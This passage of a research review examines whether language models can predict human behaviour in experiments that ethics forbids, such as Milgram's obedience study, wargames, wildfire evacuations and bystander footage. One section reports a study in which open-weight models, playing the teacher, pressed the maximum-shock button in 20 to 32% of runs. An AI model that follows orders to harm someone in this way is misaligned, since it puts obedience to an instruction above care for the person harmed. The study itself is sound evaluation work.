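The new scenario is good evidence that the model was not reciting a text about electric shocks, but much weaker evidence that it did not recognise the experiment. The scenario has the same 30 steps, the same turning points and almost the same phrases from the experimenter, so a psychology student would quickly identify it. The identical obedience rate is also ambiguous. People might obey equally often in both experiments, or the model might have learned that about three-quarters of people obey in stories with this structure, whatever the harm.

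Researchers could separate these explanations by varying details known to affect what people do. Milgram found that obedience fell as the learner came closer to the teacher. If a model's obedience rate fell by similar amounts when the same change was made in a disguised scenario, the model would have to be responding to what makes people obey, or at least have linked the scenario to the right variant of Milgram's experiment. Aher and colleagues ran only one version of each scenario.

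### Models in the participant's seat

A second kind of experiment looks similar but tests whether the models themselves obey. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 models with published weights in the teacher's position. Each model was "Alice", an assistant who had to press buttons numbered 1 to 12 when "Bob" made mistakes. Bob and the experimenter followed a fixed script. At button 9 Bob begged for the experiment to stop, and after button 11 he no longer responded. Each model went through 30 runs in each of eight conditions.

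In the condition closest to Milgram's, models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs (20%). Three models accounted for 63 of the 65, and six never pressed it. The total rose to 105 runs (32%) in another condition, where the program deleted the models' comments from the conversation and kept only the record of what they had pressed or refused. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0 to 18 out of 30.

The required answer format also affected the result. The program discarded any reply it could not read as a press or a refusal and asked again, up to ten times. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most of the discarded replies were refusals but have not confirmed this. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than a third of replies in the condition closest to Milgram's were unreadable.

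The 20% describes what these models did and is not an estimate of how many people would obey. The ideal results also differ, though one model could achieve both. A developer wants a model never to press the last button when it acts for itself, while a researcher wants simulated participants to press it as often as people would.

The two kinds of result would be related if a model's own behaviour affected its predictions about others, and the evidence on assistant training makes this plausible. Researchers could test this by running both experiments on the same models. If the models that refuse most often as Alice also predict the most refusal in people, their predictions probably reflect their training as assistants.

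### Stopping at 150 volts

Jerry Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, made the experiment acceptable by ending it early. He copied a version in which the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts, and stopped each session once the participant refused to go on or started the next question. He also screened out people who might find it too distressing and told participants several times that they could leave and keep their money. Of 40 participants, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching version.

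Burger chose this point because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it (26 of 33) continued to 450 volts. If that rate still held, about 55% of Burger's participants would have done the same (0.70 × 0.79). But the 79% comes from the 1960s, and Burger's design could not show whether it had changed.

Burger's version keeps most of what could have caused the obedience. Participants believed that the shocks were real, a scientist told them to continue, and another person protested. But it leaves out the last 300 volts. Burger observed the decision that matters if people decide at the first protest whether to obey, but the design misses any who refuse to continue only after the learner stops answering, as nine of the 40 participants did in Milgram's first experiment. Researchers can still use it to check a model's predictions for the early shocks, which is more than most target conditions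 allow.

### A victim everyone knows is unreal

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's escalating shocks without the deception. Their 34 participants played the teacher in a room with projected walls, and all knew that the learner was a computer-generated woman. Of these, 23 saw and heard her, while the other 11 mostly received her answers as text and got no protests.

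All 11 participants in the text group gave all 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 (74%) who saw the learner. Slater and colleagues had excluded one person who quit after five shocks, and counting that person lowers the second rate to 71%. Among those who saw the learner, 12 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. The average heart rate of those who saw her rose from 70 to 78 beats per minute between the rest period and the end of the session. When she stopped answering near the end, they typically waited 23 seconds before announcing the shock, compared with seven seconds in the text group.

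These reactions are evidence that a visible victim causes stress even when people know that she isn't real. The 74% is harder to interpret. It is close to Milgram's 65%, but some participants said they could continue only because they kept reminding themselves that nothing was happening, a reassurance Milgram's participants didn't have. The virtual learner also protested less violently than Milgram's actor, which makes it easier to continue, but the experimenter told people they could stop whenever they wanted, which makes it easier to stop. The two similar percentages may therefore have quite different causes, and a model that correctly predicted 74% for the virtual version might still predict the original result poorly.

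Better technology cannot fully solve this problem. As Slater and colleagues point out, the ethical objection would return if virtual reality became so convincing that participants could not tell it from real life. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, cites the criticism that even the 2006 virtual experiment could traumatise participants.

A later version showed more of what people do while they obey. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 people who went through a virtual obedience experiment with 20 controls. According to *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, a popular account of the research by Gonzalez-Franco and Slater, 85% finished, but many tried to help the learner by reading the correct answer more loudly. The people who identified most with the aims of science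 were more likely to continue and also tried harder to help.

A simulation that records only whether the participant pressed the switch cannot reproduce quiet resistance, such as trying to help the learner. In Aher and colleagues' simulation, the program determined which answers the learner got wrong, so a participant who tried to help could not have changed them. If such resistance is common, a model might predict the obedience rate correctly and still mislead someone estimating how much harm would result.

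Researchers can test whether a substitute keeps the cause of the behaviour by removing that cause and seeing what changes. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* describes one of Milgram's experiments, in which two actors urged the participant to raise the voltage. Without them, participants tended to choose the lowest shocks available. A virtual experiment could include the same comparison. If people gave strong shocks to a virtual victim even when nobody urged them to, their behaviour would be weak evidence of obedience. Slater and colleagues' 2006 experiment had no condition without orders, because they were studying reactions to the virtual learner rather than measuring obedience.

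### Actors who play the participant

In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) used 14 professional actors as participants. Each actor developed a character with a director, who withheld some information about what was coming, and then played that character in one of five restaged versions of Milgram's experiment. This let the researchers follow Milgram's own procedure up to the maximum shock, which newer designs had avoided.

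Using actors as a substitute leaves out ordinary participants, who act as themselves and have to live with the result. An actor can put some of the responsibility on the character, but is still in a real room under real pressure and may feel some of what the character would feel.

Of all the human substitutes, this one most resembles a simulated participant, because the actor and the model both work out how a described person would behave. If actors and a model received the same descriptions and their characters stopped obeying at different points, the difference might show what the pressure of being in the room adds to the description. But the study had only 14 actors across five conditions, an average of fewer than three per condition, which is too few to provide an obedience rate for checking a model's predictions.

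### Wargames and the missing war

Nobody can start a war to study it, so governments use wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams chose a response in the second move. Each team could choose among 21 actions over the two moves.

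OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. Each simulated 80 games by writing out the discussion within a team of six and then choosing the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The differences for these actions were not statistically significant, but that is a generous standard. If half of 48 teams choose an action, the 95% interval for that share is about 14 percentage points either way, so a gap of 10 points could still count as a match.

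Other models did better on some measures than the one with the most matches. GPT-3.5's choices depended on how well trained the weapon's crew was, whereas the experts' did not. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. Of the human teams that avoided aggressive actions in the first move, 65% chose them in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. These figures are more useful for studying how crises escalate than the number of matching actions.

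Lamparth and colleagues also described all the players on a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, but neither description significantly changed any model's choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. This is a serious problem for simulated participants. The models are old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better, but anyone using them for a crisis simulation should repeat the test with equally extreme characters.

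Wargames are permissible because nobody dies and no player has to answer for the outcome. In a real crisis, the risk of deaths and of being held responsible are the most obvious reasons for restraint. Comparing a model with expert players therefore tests how well it predicts play in a game, and applying the result to a war requires a separate argument. If the experts are bolder in the game than they would be in office, a model that matched their play perfectly would overestimate their boldness in office by the same amount.

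### What people say and what they do

When an experiment is forbidden, researchers often ask people what they would do in it. The say-do gap is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do. The students Milgram asked to predict obedience in his experiment were mainly judging others, but their forecasts show how large such a gap can be.

FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What We Say and What We Do*, compared hypothetical and real choices between keeping money and sparing another person pain. Participants could keep a sum of money or give some of it up to spare another person electric shocks. Participants who chose for real kept more money, and so let the other person suffer more, than hypothetical answers had suggested. In a second study, describing the situation in more detail brought the hypothetical answers closer to the real choices.

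Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful shock. They could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead, though no mouse was actually shocked. When the choice was hypothetical, 66% said they would press the button. When participants faced the cages and believed the shock was real, 84% pressed it. Each participant's answers to hypothetical dilemmas also did not predict what that participant did with the mice.

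In both studies, people were more willing to cause pain than hypothetical answers suggested, but for different reasons. FeldmanHall's participants profited from it, while Bostyn's reduced the number of animals in pain. A researcher therefore can't correct a model's predictions by assuming that people behave more selfishly than they claim, because that might help with the first study but would make no sense for the second.

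A model trained on text could learn from opinions about what people would do, which appear in surveys, moral debates and advice columns, or from accounts of what people did, which appear in court records, memoirs and published experiments. The conference slides for *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* give three figures for Milgram's experiment: 0 to 3% in the forecasts, 65% in the experiment and 75% in the simulation. For this experiment at least, the model's answer is much closer to what people did than to the forecasts.

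A model's accuracy on Milgram's experiment is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere, however, because texts that mention the experiment usually give its surprising result. Where no human data exist, most of what people have written about a condition will be opinion, fiction or analogy, which shifts the model's answer towards what people say they would do. Assistant training probably shifts it further that way. A researcher should therefore not expect the model's predictions to be as close to real behaviour there as they were for Milgram.

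Researchers can test whether a model has learned what people say they would do, what they actually do, or how the two differ. They would run a new study with a hypothetical and a real version, and ask the model to predict both results before they are published. Suppose 40% of people say they would give a painful shock and 60% actually give one. A model that predicts 40% for both versions has learned what people say, and one that predicts 60% for both has learned what they do. Only a model that predicts about 40% for the hypothetical version and 60% for the real one has learned the difference. Researchers would need to see that last result across many studies before trusting a model to predict conduct in a forbidden situation from people's opinions about it.

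### Three permitted steps and a forbidden fourth

A graded series is a set of mild versions of an experiment, each harsher than the last, that lets researchers see how people and a model respond as the harshness increases. In a hypothetical study, an experimenter orders participants to give real but safe electric shocks to volunteers who have agreed to receive them. The shocks have four levels of pain, and an ethics board approves only the first three. The researchers record the model's predictions for all four levels before they recruit anyone, then test 500 people at each approved level.

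| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who obeyed | 90% | 82% | 62% | – |
| Model's prediction | 94% | 87% | 69% | 40% |
| Model's error, in points | +4 | +5 | +7 | unknown |

The researchers first pretend that level 3 is forbidden too. Obedience fell by 8 points from level 1 to level 2, so a straight line predicts 74% at level 3. The model predicted 69%, but its predictions for the first two levels were 4.5 points too high on average, so its corrected prediction is 64.5%. The actual rate was 62%, so the line missed by 12 points and the corrected prediction by 2.5. With 500 people per level, the line's miss has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model correctly predicted a steeper fall that was not apparent from the first two human results.

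The researchers can now forecast obedience at level 4. If the model's error stays at its average of 5.3 points, about 35% of people would obey. If the error keeps growing linearly, it reaches 8.3 points and the forecast is about 32%. Extending a straight line through the three human results, without using the model, gives 50%. The researchers have some reason to prefer the model-based forecasts, because the model did better than the straight line when they could check it.

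One success is weak evidence, since a poor model could also get level 3 right by luck. The researchers could repeat the procedure with other harms, such as loud noise or the loss of money, and count how often the model predicts the third step more accurately than the straight line does. A good record would make its prediction for the fourth step more credible, but would not rule out a sudden collapse in obedience just above level 3, like the one in the threshold model.

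The fourth level may differ in more than pain. Participants in a university study can reasonably assume that somebody has checked its safety, and at the permitted levels they are right. That trust may be one reason they obey. The researchers can estimate its effect at level 3 by telling only half of the participants that a doctor has approved the shocks. If the reassurance raises obedience by 15 points, and people at level 4 would not believe it, the forecast of 35% falls to about 20%. This assumes that trust matters as much at level 4 as at level 3, and that the model's 40% did not already include the effect of losing that trust.

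Milgram's experiments include a real series with all four steps. He reports in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that 65% of participants obeyed fully when they only heard the learner pound on the wall, 62.5% when they could hear his voice and 40% when he sat in the same room. In the fourth version, participants had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate, and 30% obeyed, close to the 31% predicted by a straight line fitted to the first three results.

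The match is partly luck, because each version had 40 participants, so the line's prediction has a standard error of about 12 points. Even so, a simple line through human results came far closer to the result it predicted than the psychology students, who had no data, came to the first result. A language model would have to predict better than such a line to be worth using. Milgram's series cannot test this, because the 30% figure has been in print for half a century and a model may reproduce it from its training data.

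## Natural experiments: disasters, epidemics and filmed emergencies

Wildfires and epidemics expose people to dangers that no ethics board would let researchers impose, and those people often leave some record of what they did. Researchers can compare that record with a model's prediction. If the model's training data end before the disaster, it cannot have been trained on the outcome, whereas it has probably been trained on the results of Milgram's experiments.

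### What makes an event usable as a test

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people and not others to a condition, so researchers can compare how the two groups behave. For example, New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states to see how the increase affected employment. They could not assign restaurants at random, as they would in a field experiment, so their comparison is valid only if employment would have followed the same trend in both states without the increase.

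The Eaton fire near Los Angeles may offer a comparison of this kind for evacuation. According to *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026), it started at 18:18 on 7 January 2025, but the part of Altadena west of Lake Avenue got no evacuation order until 3:25 the next morning. All 17 people who died in the fire were west of Lake Avenue. Suppose location data showed that by 3:00 that morning, 80% of residents had left an area with an early order and 45% had left the area without one. The 35-point difference would estimate the effect of the order, but only if the fire threatened both areas at about the same time and their residents were equally able to leave.

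Researchers can use a record that 60% of a town's residents evacuated to check whether a model predicted the right rate. They need a comparison group to check whether the model also correctly predicts how an earlier evacuation order would have changed that rate.

Researchers also need a model whose training cut-off falls before the event, a measured outcome, and a prediction recorded in advance. Without that record, they can keep adjusting the prompt until the prediction matches the outcome. Nobody knows where the next fire will start, but researchers can publish their model, prompt and scoring rule beforehand, and fill in the time of day and the wording of the order once the fire has begun.

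### Three wildfires

*From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicted which residents left their homes in three American wildfires. The outcomes came from surveys taken 5 to 15 months after each fire. Of the people who answered, 89% had left in the Carr fire of 2018, 81% in the Kincade fire of 2019 and 54% in the Marshall fire of 2021.

The FLARE system gives a language model a resident's survey answers. The model first describes how threatened the resident felt, then predicts whether they left. During training, FLARE stores each wrong prediction with the correct answer and the model's explanation of its mistake. When the model makes a new prediction, FLARE shows it the most similar stored cases.

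In the main test, the researchers pooled the three surveys, trained FLARE on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest. FLARE was right 89.5% of the time when it used Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model. GPT-4o on its own was right 73.8% of the time, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, 69.7%. The published error rates imply that about 71% of the people in the test had left, so always predicting "left" would have done almost as well as GPT-4o. FLARE clearly did better, but it was trained on other residents' answers about the same fires, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict behaviour in a new fire.

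In a second test, more relevant to a new disaster, the researchers trained FLARE on one fire and tested it on another in a different state. The table gives the results with Claude 3.5. The predicted rates are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Tested on | People who left | FLARE's predicted rate | Rate in the training fire | Individual decisions FLARE got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
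| Kincade fire | 81% | 63% | 54% | 76.5% |
| Marshall fire | 61% | 54% | 81% | 87.0% |

(The Marshall rate is higher here than in the full survey because the test used only some of the respondents.)

For the Kincade fire, predicting that everyone would leave would have been correct for 81% of people, a higher accuracy than FLARE's. But that prediction is wrong for everyone who stayed, and FLARE correctly identified 87% of them. FLARE's predicted evacuation rates were 18 points too low for Kincade and 7 points too low for Marshall. Copying the rate from the training fire would have given an estimate 27 points too low for Kincade and 20 points too high for Marshall, so FLARE had learned more than the training fire's evacuation rate.

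Nobody could have made these predictions before the fires, because FLARE used answers that people gave months later, including how much danger they remembered. Someone who fled may remember more danger than a neighbour who stayed, so the model could infer the decision from the memory. Both language models also came out after the fires, so their training data could have included reports about the fires. The model tended to give moderate ratings of threat and risk to people who had reported extreme ones, although Chen, Wang and colleagues note that extreme perceptions often drive the decision to leave.

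R-SEAT's *Persona Based Hurricane Evacuation Travel Demand Analysis*, a project due to end in March 2027, is building simulated residents of the rural Florida Panhandle from a household survey so that planners can try out evacuation scenarios. The project could provide a better test if the team published its simulated evacuation rates before the next hurricane, so that they could be compared with traffic counts and a later survey.

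### A heatwave in Philadelphia

In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) tested their simulation against a more independent outcome. They simulated 369 Philadelphia residents in normal weather and during a heatwave in July 2024, then compared the simulated activities with those of 603 real residents surveyed during the heatwave. They did not use the survey answers to build or prompt the simulated residents, but they ran the simulation after the heatwave.

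The plain version of the simulation came from AgentSociety, an existing platform on which simulated people choose activities according to needs such as hunger and safety. The grounded version added census descriptions and typical daily routines from a time-use survey. On heatwave days, simulated hourly activities correlated with real ones at 0.35 in the plain version and 0.84 in the grounded version. The plain version's residents spent much of the day eating and sleeping and did almost no work.

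Most of this improvement probably has little to do with heat. People sleep at night and work during the day in any weather, so a simulation that starts from real routines will match much of a heatwave day even if it doesn't account for temperature. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured how much the share of people doing each activity changed between normal and heatwave days. The average change was 8.2 percentage points in the human data. The grounded version reproduced 46% of this and the plain version 21%. Neither percentage measures the direction of change, although the researchers report separately that the grounded version got the two main changes right.

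The paper omits an obvious baseline, a forecast that people will behave as they do on a normal day. The error of this forecast equals the size of the change in behaviour, which is about 8.2 points if the researchers averaged over the same hours and activities throughout. The grounded version's average error on heatwave days was 8.1 points, so under that assumption it did hardly any better than this baseline.

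Some of the 8.2 points may not be due to the heat, because the normal-day figures come from 2023 time-use diaries and the heatwave figures come from a different questionnaire with broader categories. The whole city was hot, so no comparison group answered the same questionnaire in normal weather. The grounded version's weak reaction could also come from its prompt, which told the simulated residents to follow their routine unless they had a reason to change it.

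Phone location data can avoid the problem of a changed questionnaire. *CityBehavEx* (2026), which presents another city simulator, uses records from Nagoya, Japan, that include 25,000 people over 60 ordinary days and the 15 disaster days that followed. Researchers could use such data to score a model only on how well it predicts people's departures from their own usual movements.

### Epidemics and sudden policy changes

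Researchers who simulate epidemics often have no direct record of individual behaviour to compare their results with. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) describes a simulation set in Dewberry Hollow, a virtual town whose residents are all language models. Their differing attitudes to risk led to several waves of infection, much as in real epidemics. But as *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026) points out, a plausible epidemic does not show that the simulated behaviour is right.

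Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The average falls to 1.5 if half of infected people isolate completely and the rest change nothing, or if every infected person cuts their contacts by half. The two populations produce similar epidemics on average, but a health department that wants to pay people to stay at home needs to know which population it has.

Some researchers also adjust a simulation until its results look realistic. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) simulated attitudes to vaccination among 100 people. To align the results with the real world, the researchers gave the simulation a warm-up period and adjusted the simulated people's attitudes. This may be reasonable when comparing policies, but the adjustment then partly explains any match with real vaccination attitudes. The researchers also found answers that did not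 fit the simulated people's demographic profiles, and they warn against using the simulation as definitive policy guidance.

*The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) uses real survey responses to set up its simulated people, then examines how closely they behave like real ones. This comparison tests prediction only to the extent that the survey answers did not already reveal the behaviour. Leakage is an even larger problem for Covid-19, because current models were trained on years of reports about who wore masks, stayed at home and refused vaccines.

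*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) studied the US government layoffs of 2025 under the Department of Government Efficiency. Political scientists wanted to know how people had seen each agency before the layoffs, but experts asked afterwards already knew which agencies had been targeted. Wu had language models compare agencies in pairs and turned the answers into scores for how liberal or conservative each agency seemed. The scores matched earlier expert ratings and predicted which agencies the department targeted.

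The match with earlier ratings is useful evidence, although those ratings may have been in the training data. "Predicted" here means a statistical association found after the event. A model trained on news about the layoffs has the same hindsight as the experts. The outcome is also a decision by officials, so it is weak evidence of how the workers or the public reacted.

### Mass panic

*Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) describes most evacuations as fairly smooth and orderly, although many people expect a crowd in danger to panic. Some evacuations do end in terrible accidents. But *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008), a review of crowd research, reports that panic, in the usual sense of selfish and antisocial behaviour that spreads through a large group, played no role in many crowd disasters. People can die in a crush without anyone behaving selfishly, because those at the back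 may not know that somebody in front has fallen.

A language model could learn the popular belief because people write less about orderly evacuations. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 evacuations end in a crush, and that journalists write 50 reports about each of those and one about each of the others. Then 500 of the 1,490 reports, or 34%, describe a crush, although only 1% of the evacuations ended in one. Novels and films would raise the share further. The training text also includes the research that contradicts the belief, so the model's answer may depend on how the prompt is worded.

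No published study appears to have tested whether language models predict too much panic. Simulations with panic built in cannot test this. In *A Cognition-Emotion-Personality Framework for Modeling Human-Like Awareness and Behavior in Emergency Evacuations* (2026), for example, simulated people enter a panic state once their fear passes a threshold, and collisions and trampling follow. Because the designers wrote that rule, the trampling is not evidence of how people behave.

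Other simulations rely more on the language model. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, simulated people fleeing a moving threat in a public square. Of those who knew a usable exit, 89.5% got out, compared with 1.05% of those who did not. In a real square, the gap would probably be smaller, because people who don't know the way can follow those who do. Researchers could check this against footage of a real attack.

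*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of about 13,000 people at a university graduation, with GPT-4.1 making their decisions. When there was a bomb threat, some hurried to the exits and others looked for their families. Researchers could compare the simulated crowd with a real one at an ordinary graduation, but they could not learn from a calm event how many parents would go back into a building to look for a child.

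### Bystanders on camera

In 1964, newspapers reported that 38 witnesses did nothing while Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York. Later research found that account exaggerated, but it inspired an experiment in which participants joined a discussion over headphones and heard another participant, actually a recording, have a seizure. The more other people they believed were listening, the less often they helped.

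In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied real conflicts using CCTV footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did. The rates were similar in all three countries. The footage included conflicts that the police never heard about, which matters because bystanders may have ended some of those before anyone called the police.

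The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment measured whether a particular person helped, while the CCTV study recorded whether anyone did. The table shows what the first measure implies for the second if people decide independently. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

| Potential helpers | 1 | 2 | 5 |
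|---|---|---|---|
| People who helped in the experiment | 85% | 62% | 31% |
| Chance that at least one helps | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Plain simulated participants who helped | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Simulated participants with two added modules | 92% | 69% | 31% |

The last two rows come from *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), which repeated the seizure experiment with 26 simulated students. In the plain version, almost everyone helped regardless of group size, contrary to the textbook result. Assistant training might explain this. The researchers tried several additions, and the version with both imagination of the future and self-reflection came closest to the human figures. They were matching a result that has been in print since the 1960s, so the close fit is weak evidence about what either version would predict for a street fight.

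Nobody seems to have compared a language model's predictions with the CCTV record. The most relevant benchmark, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, lists a bystander experiment among those not yet run. In its tests so far, models showed some classic effects only when the prompt named the experiment. Researchers could similarly describe a filmed conflict to a model, with and without the words "bystander effect", and ask how likely a given bystander is to step in and how likely it is that anyone does. A model that has learned only the popular belief would give low probabilities for both.

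The effect of bystanders on helping may also depend on how dangerous the emergency is. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which the presence of others did not reduce helping in violent or dangerous emergencies and could increase it. A model that applied the result of the seizure experiment to a knife fight could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

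CCTV footage provides only observational data, because nobody assigned the number of bystanders and there is no comparison group. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene*, the cameras covered areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The selection of footage can also affect the results. For *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights*, police camera operators in Amsterdam recorded conflicts, and researchers kept the recordings with good enough pictures. These had no sound, so a researcher could easily miss a bystander who only shouted at the attacker to stop.

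### How well people forecast social change

An imperfect model may still be useful if it predicts better than the experts a government would otherwise ask. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change*, tested such experts in two forecasting tournaments that began in 2020. Teams of social scientists received past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and submitted monthly forecasts for the following year. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second, six months later, had 120 and let teams update their forecasts.

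On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the past average would continue or that next month would be like this month. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

These tournaments had recorded forecasts, measured outcomes and simple baselines, which are most of what a good test needs. Researchers could enter a language model in a new tournament on the same terms, as long as the outcomes came after its training cut-off. Beating the average expert would be a modest achievement unless the model also beat the simple baselines.

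The results may not carry over to emergencies. Life satisfaction usually changes slowly, so predicting no change works well in most months. It fails when people suddenly have to leave their homes, which is when a government most needs help. A score averaged over a year could hide this failure, because a model might do well in eleven quiet months and be badly wrong in the month of the disaster.

### Missing people and tangled causes

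Surveys after a disaster reach only some of the people who were in it. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 residents flee and 200 stay. If 400 of those who fled settle elsewhere and researchers cannot find them, a survey of the rest gives an evacuation rate of 400 out of 600, or 67%, instead of 80%. A model that correctly predicted 80% would seem to be 13 points wrong. Surveys also miss the dead, who are usually too few to change the overall rate much but matter most for studying why people leave too late. Phone data have gaps too, because batteries run out and masts burn down.

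It is also hard to tell which feature of a disaster people were reacting to. The Eaton fire started in the evening and burned through the night, and the late evacuation order reached people who may have been asleep. If a model predicted that more of them would leave than did, it may have been wrong about the effect of the order, the darkness or both. Another fire would help separate these causes only if it differed in one of them and little else.

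### Five disasters

Suppose researchers do everything right in five disasters, with a model trained before all of them. They subtract the actual evacuation rate from the predicted one and get errors of +12, −5, +3, +15 and −10 percentage points. The average error is +3 points, so the model seems to have little overall bias. But the errors have a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the model's average error in disasters of this kind is

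3 ± 2.78 × 10.7 / √5, or about −10 to +16 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough idea of how much the errors vary. The range for a single new disaster is wider still:

3 ± 2.78 × 10.7 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −30 to +36 points

If the model predicts that 60% of people will leave in the sixth disaster, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 90%. A city would need far more buses and shelter beds if 90% left than if 24% did.

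A simpler score does not help much. If the model correctly predicts in all five disasters whether more than half of the residents will leave, the 95% interval for its long-run success rate still extends down to 48%. If it is right in four of the five, the interval runs from 28% to 99%.

Surveying more people in each disaster would barely narrow these ranges, because most of the variation comes from differences between the disasters. With 300 respondents, the sampling error in each evacuation rate is only about 3 points. Including more disasters would narrow the ranges, but only up to a point. With 30 disasters and the same average and spread of errors, the range for the next one would still be about −19 to +25 points.

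These calculations assume that the next disaster comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. Testing a model on five wildfires would give no such range for a chemical leak. Collecting 30 comparable disasters could also take many years, and by then researchers would probably have replaced the model several times.

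## Historical records and models trained only on older text

Researchers can study thousands of past disasters instead of waiting for new ones. Some bear directly on the obedience question. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered nearly 500 men to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly people of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. According to *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen accepted the offer before the shooting began. Unlike in a staged experiment or a wargame between experts, real people died.

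A researcher could describe that morning to a language model, ask how many men would step forward, and compare the answer with the record. Wars, famines and nuclear crises seem to offer the same check. But an ordinary model's training text includes many discussions of Browning's book, so a correct answer may only repeat them. Economists call this form of training leakage look-ahead bias. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it to the problem of a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 but cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed.

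Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such instructions work unreliably, especially when the later knowledge is connected to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model asked how likely a Jewish family in Berlin in 1932 was to emigrate could avoid mentioning any later event and still overestimate the chance, because its training text makes the danger obvious.

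### Renaming the countries

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 play the governments in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period. To stop the models from recalling what had happened, they changed the countries' names and some minor facts. Each government received a description of its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policies and public mood. It then reacted to a triggering event, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. It could wait, mobilise, declare war, send messages, or propose and accept alliances and treaties.

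Renaming a country does little to disguise it if the description still identifies it. The description of Britain in 1914 mentions a small island with large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined. Removing these details would disguise the country better, but they are also among the reasons Britain acted as it did. If researchers change enough facts to prevent recognition, what Britain did in 1914 may no longer be the right answer for the disguised country.

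The descriptions also contain hindsight. They include each country's gross domestic product, a measure that economists developed in the 1930s. In the triggering event, Serbia sends the assassins, although the Serbian government's responsibility was a central dispute of the crisis. The prompt has each government list potential allies and then potential enemies before it acts, which could push the simulation towards two hostile blocs regardless of what the model has learned about diplomacy.

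In one example from the simulation, however, GPT-4 playing France considered joining Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The real France stood by Russia, which supported Serbia. This answer is evidence that the model was not only recalling history, but it is also a poor prediction.

Hua and colleagues wanted to use the simulation for what-if questions, such as whether a different trigger would still have led to war. There is no record to check those answers against, so the argument for trusting them depends on how well the simulation reproduces the real war. But a match could come from the model recalling the war or from the way the researchers wrote the descriptions, and in either case it would give no reason to trust the what-if answers.

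### Models whose training text stops at a date

A time-locked model is trained only on text written before a fixed date, so it has to be trained from scratch. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out that MonadGPT has no real cut-off, because its developer took a modern model and trained it further on old texts. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that further training of this kind produced imitations of period prose that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real historical text.

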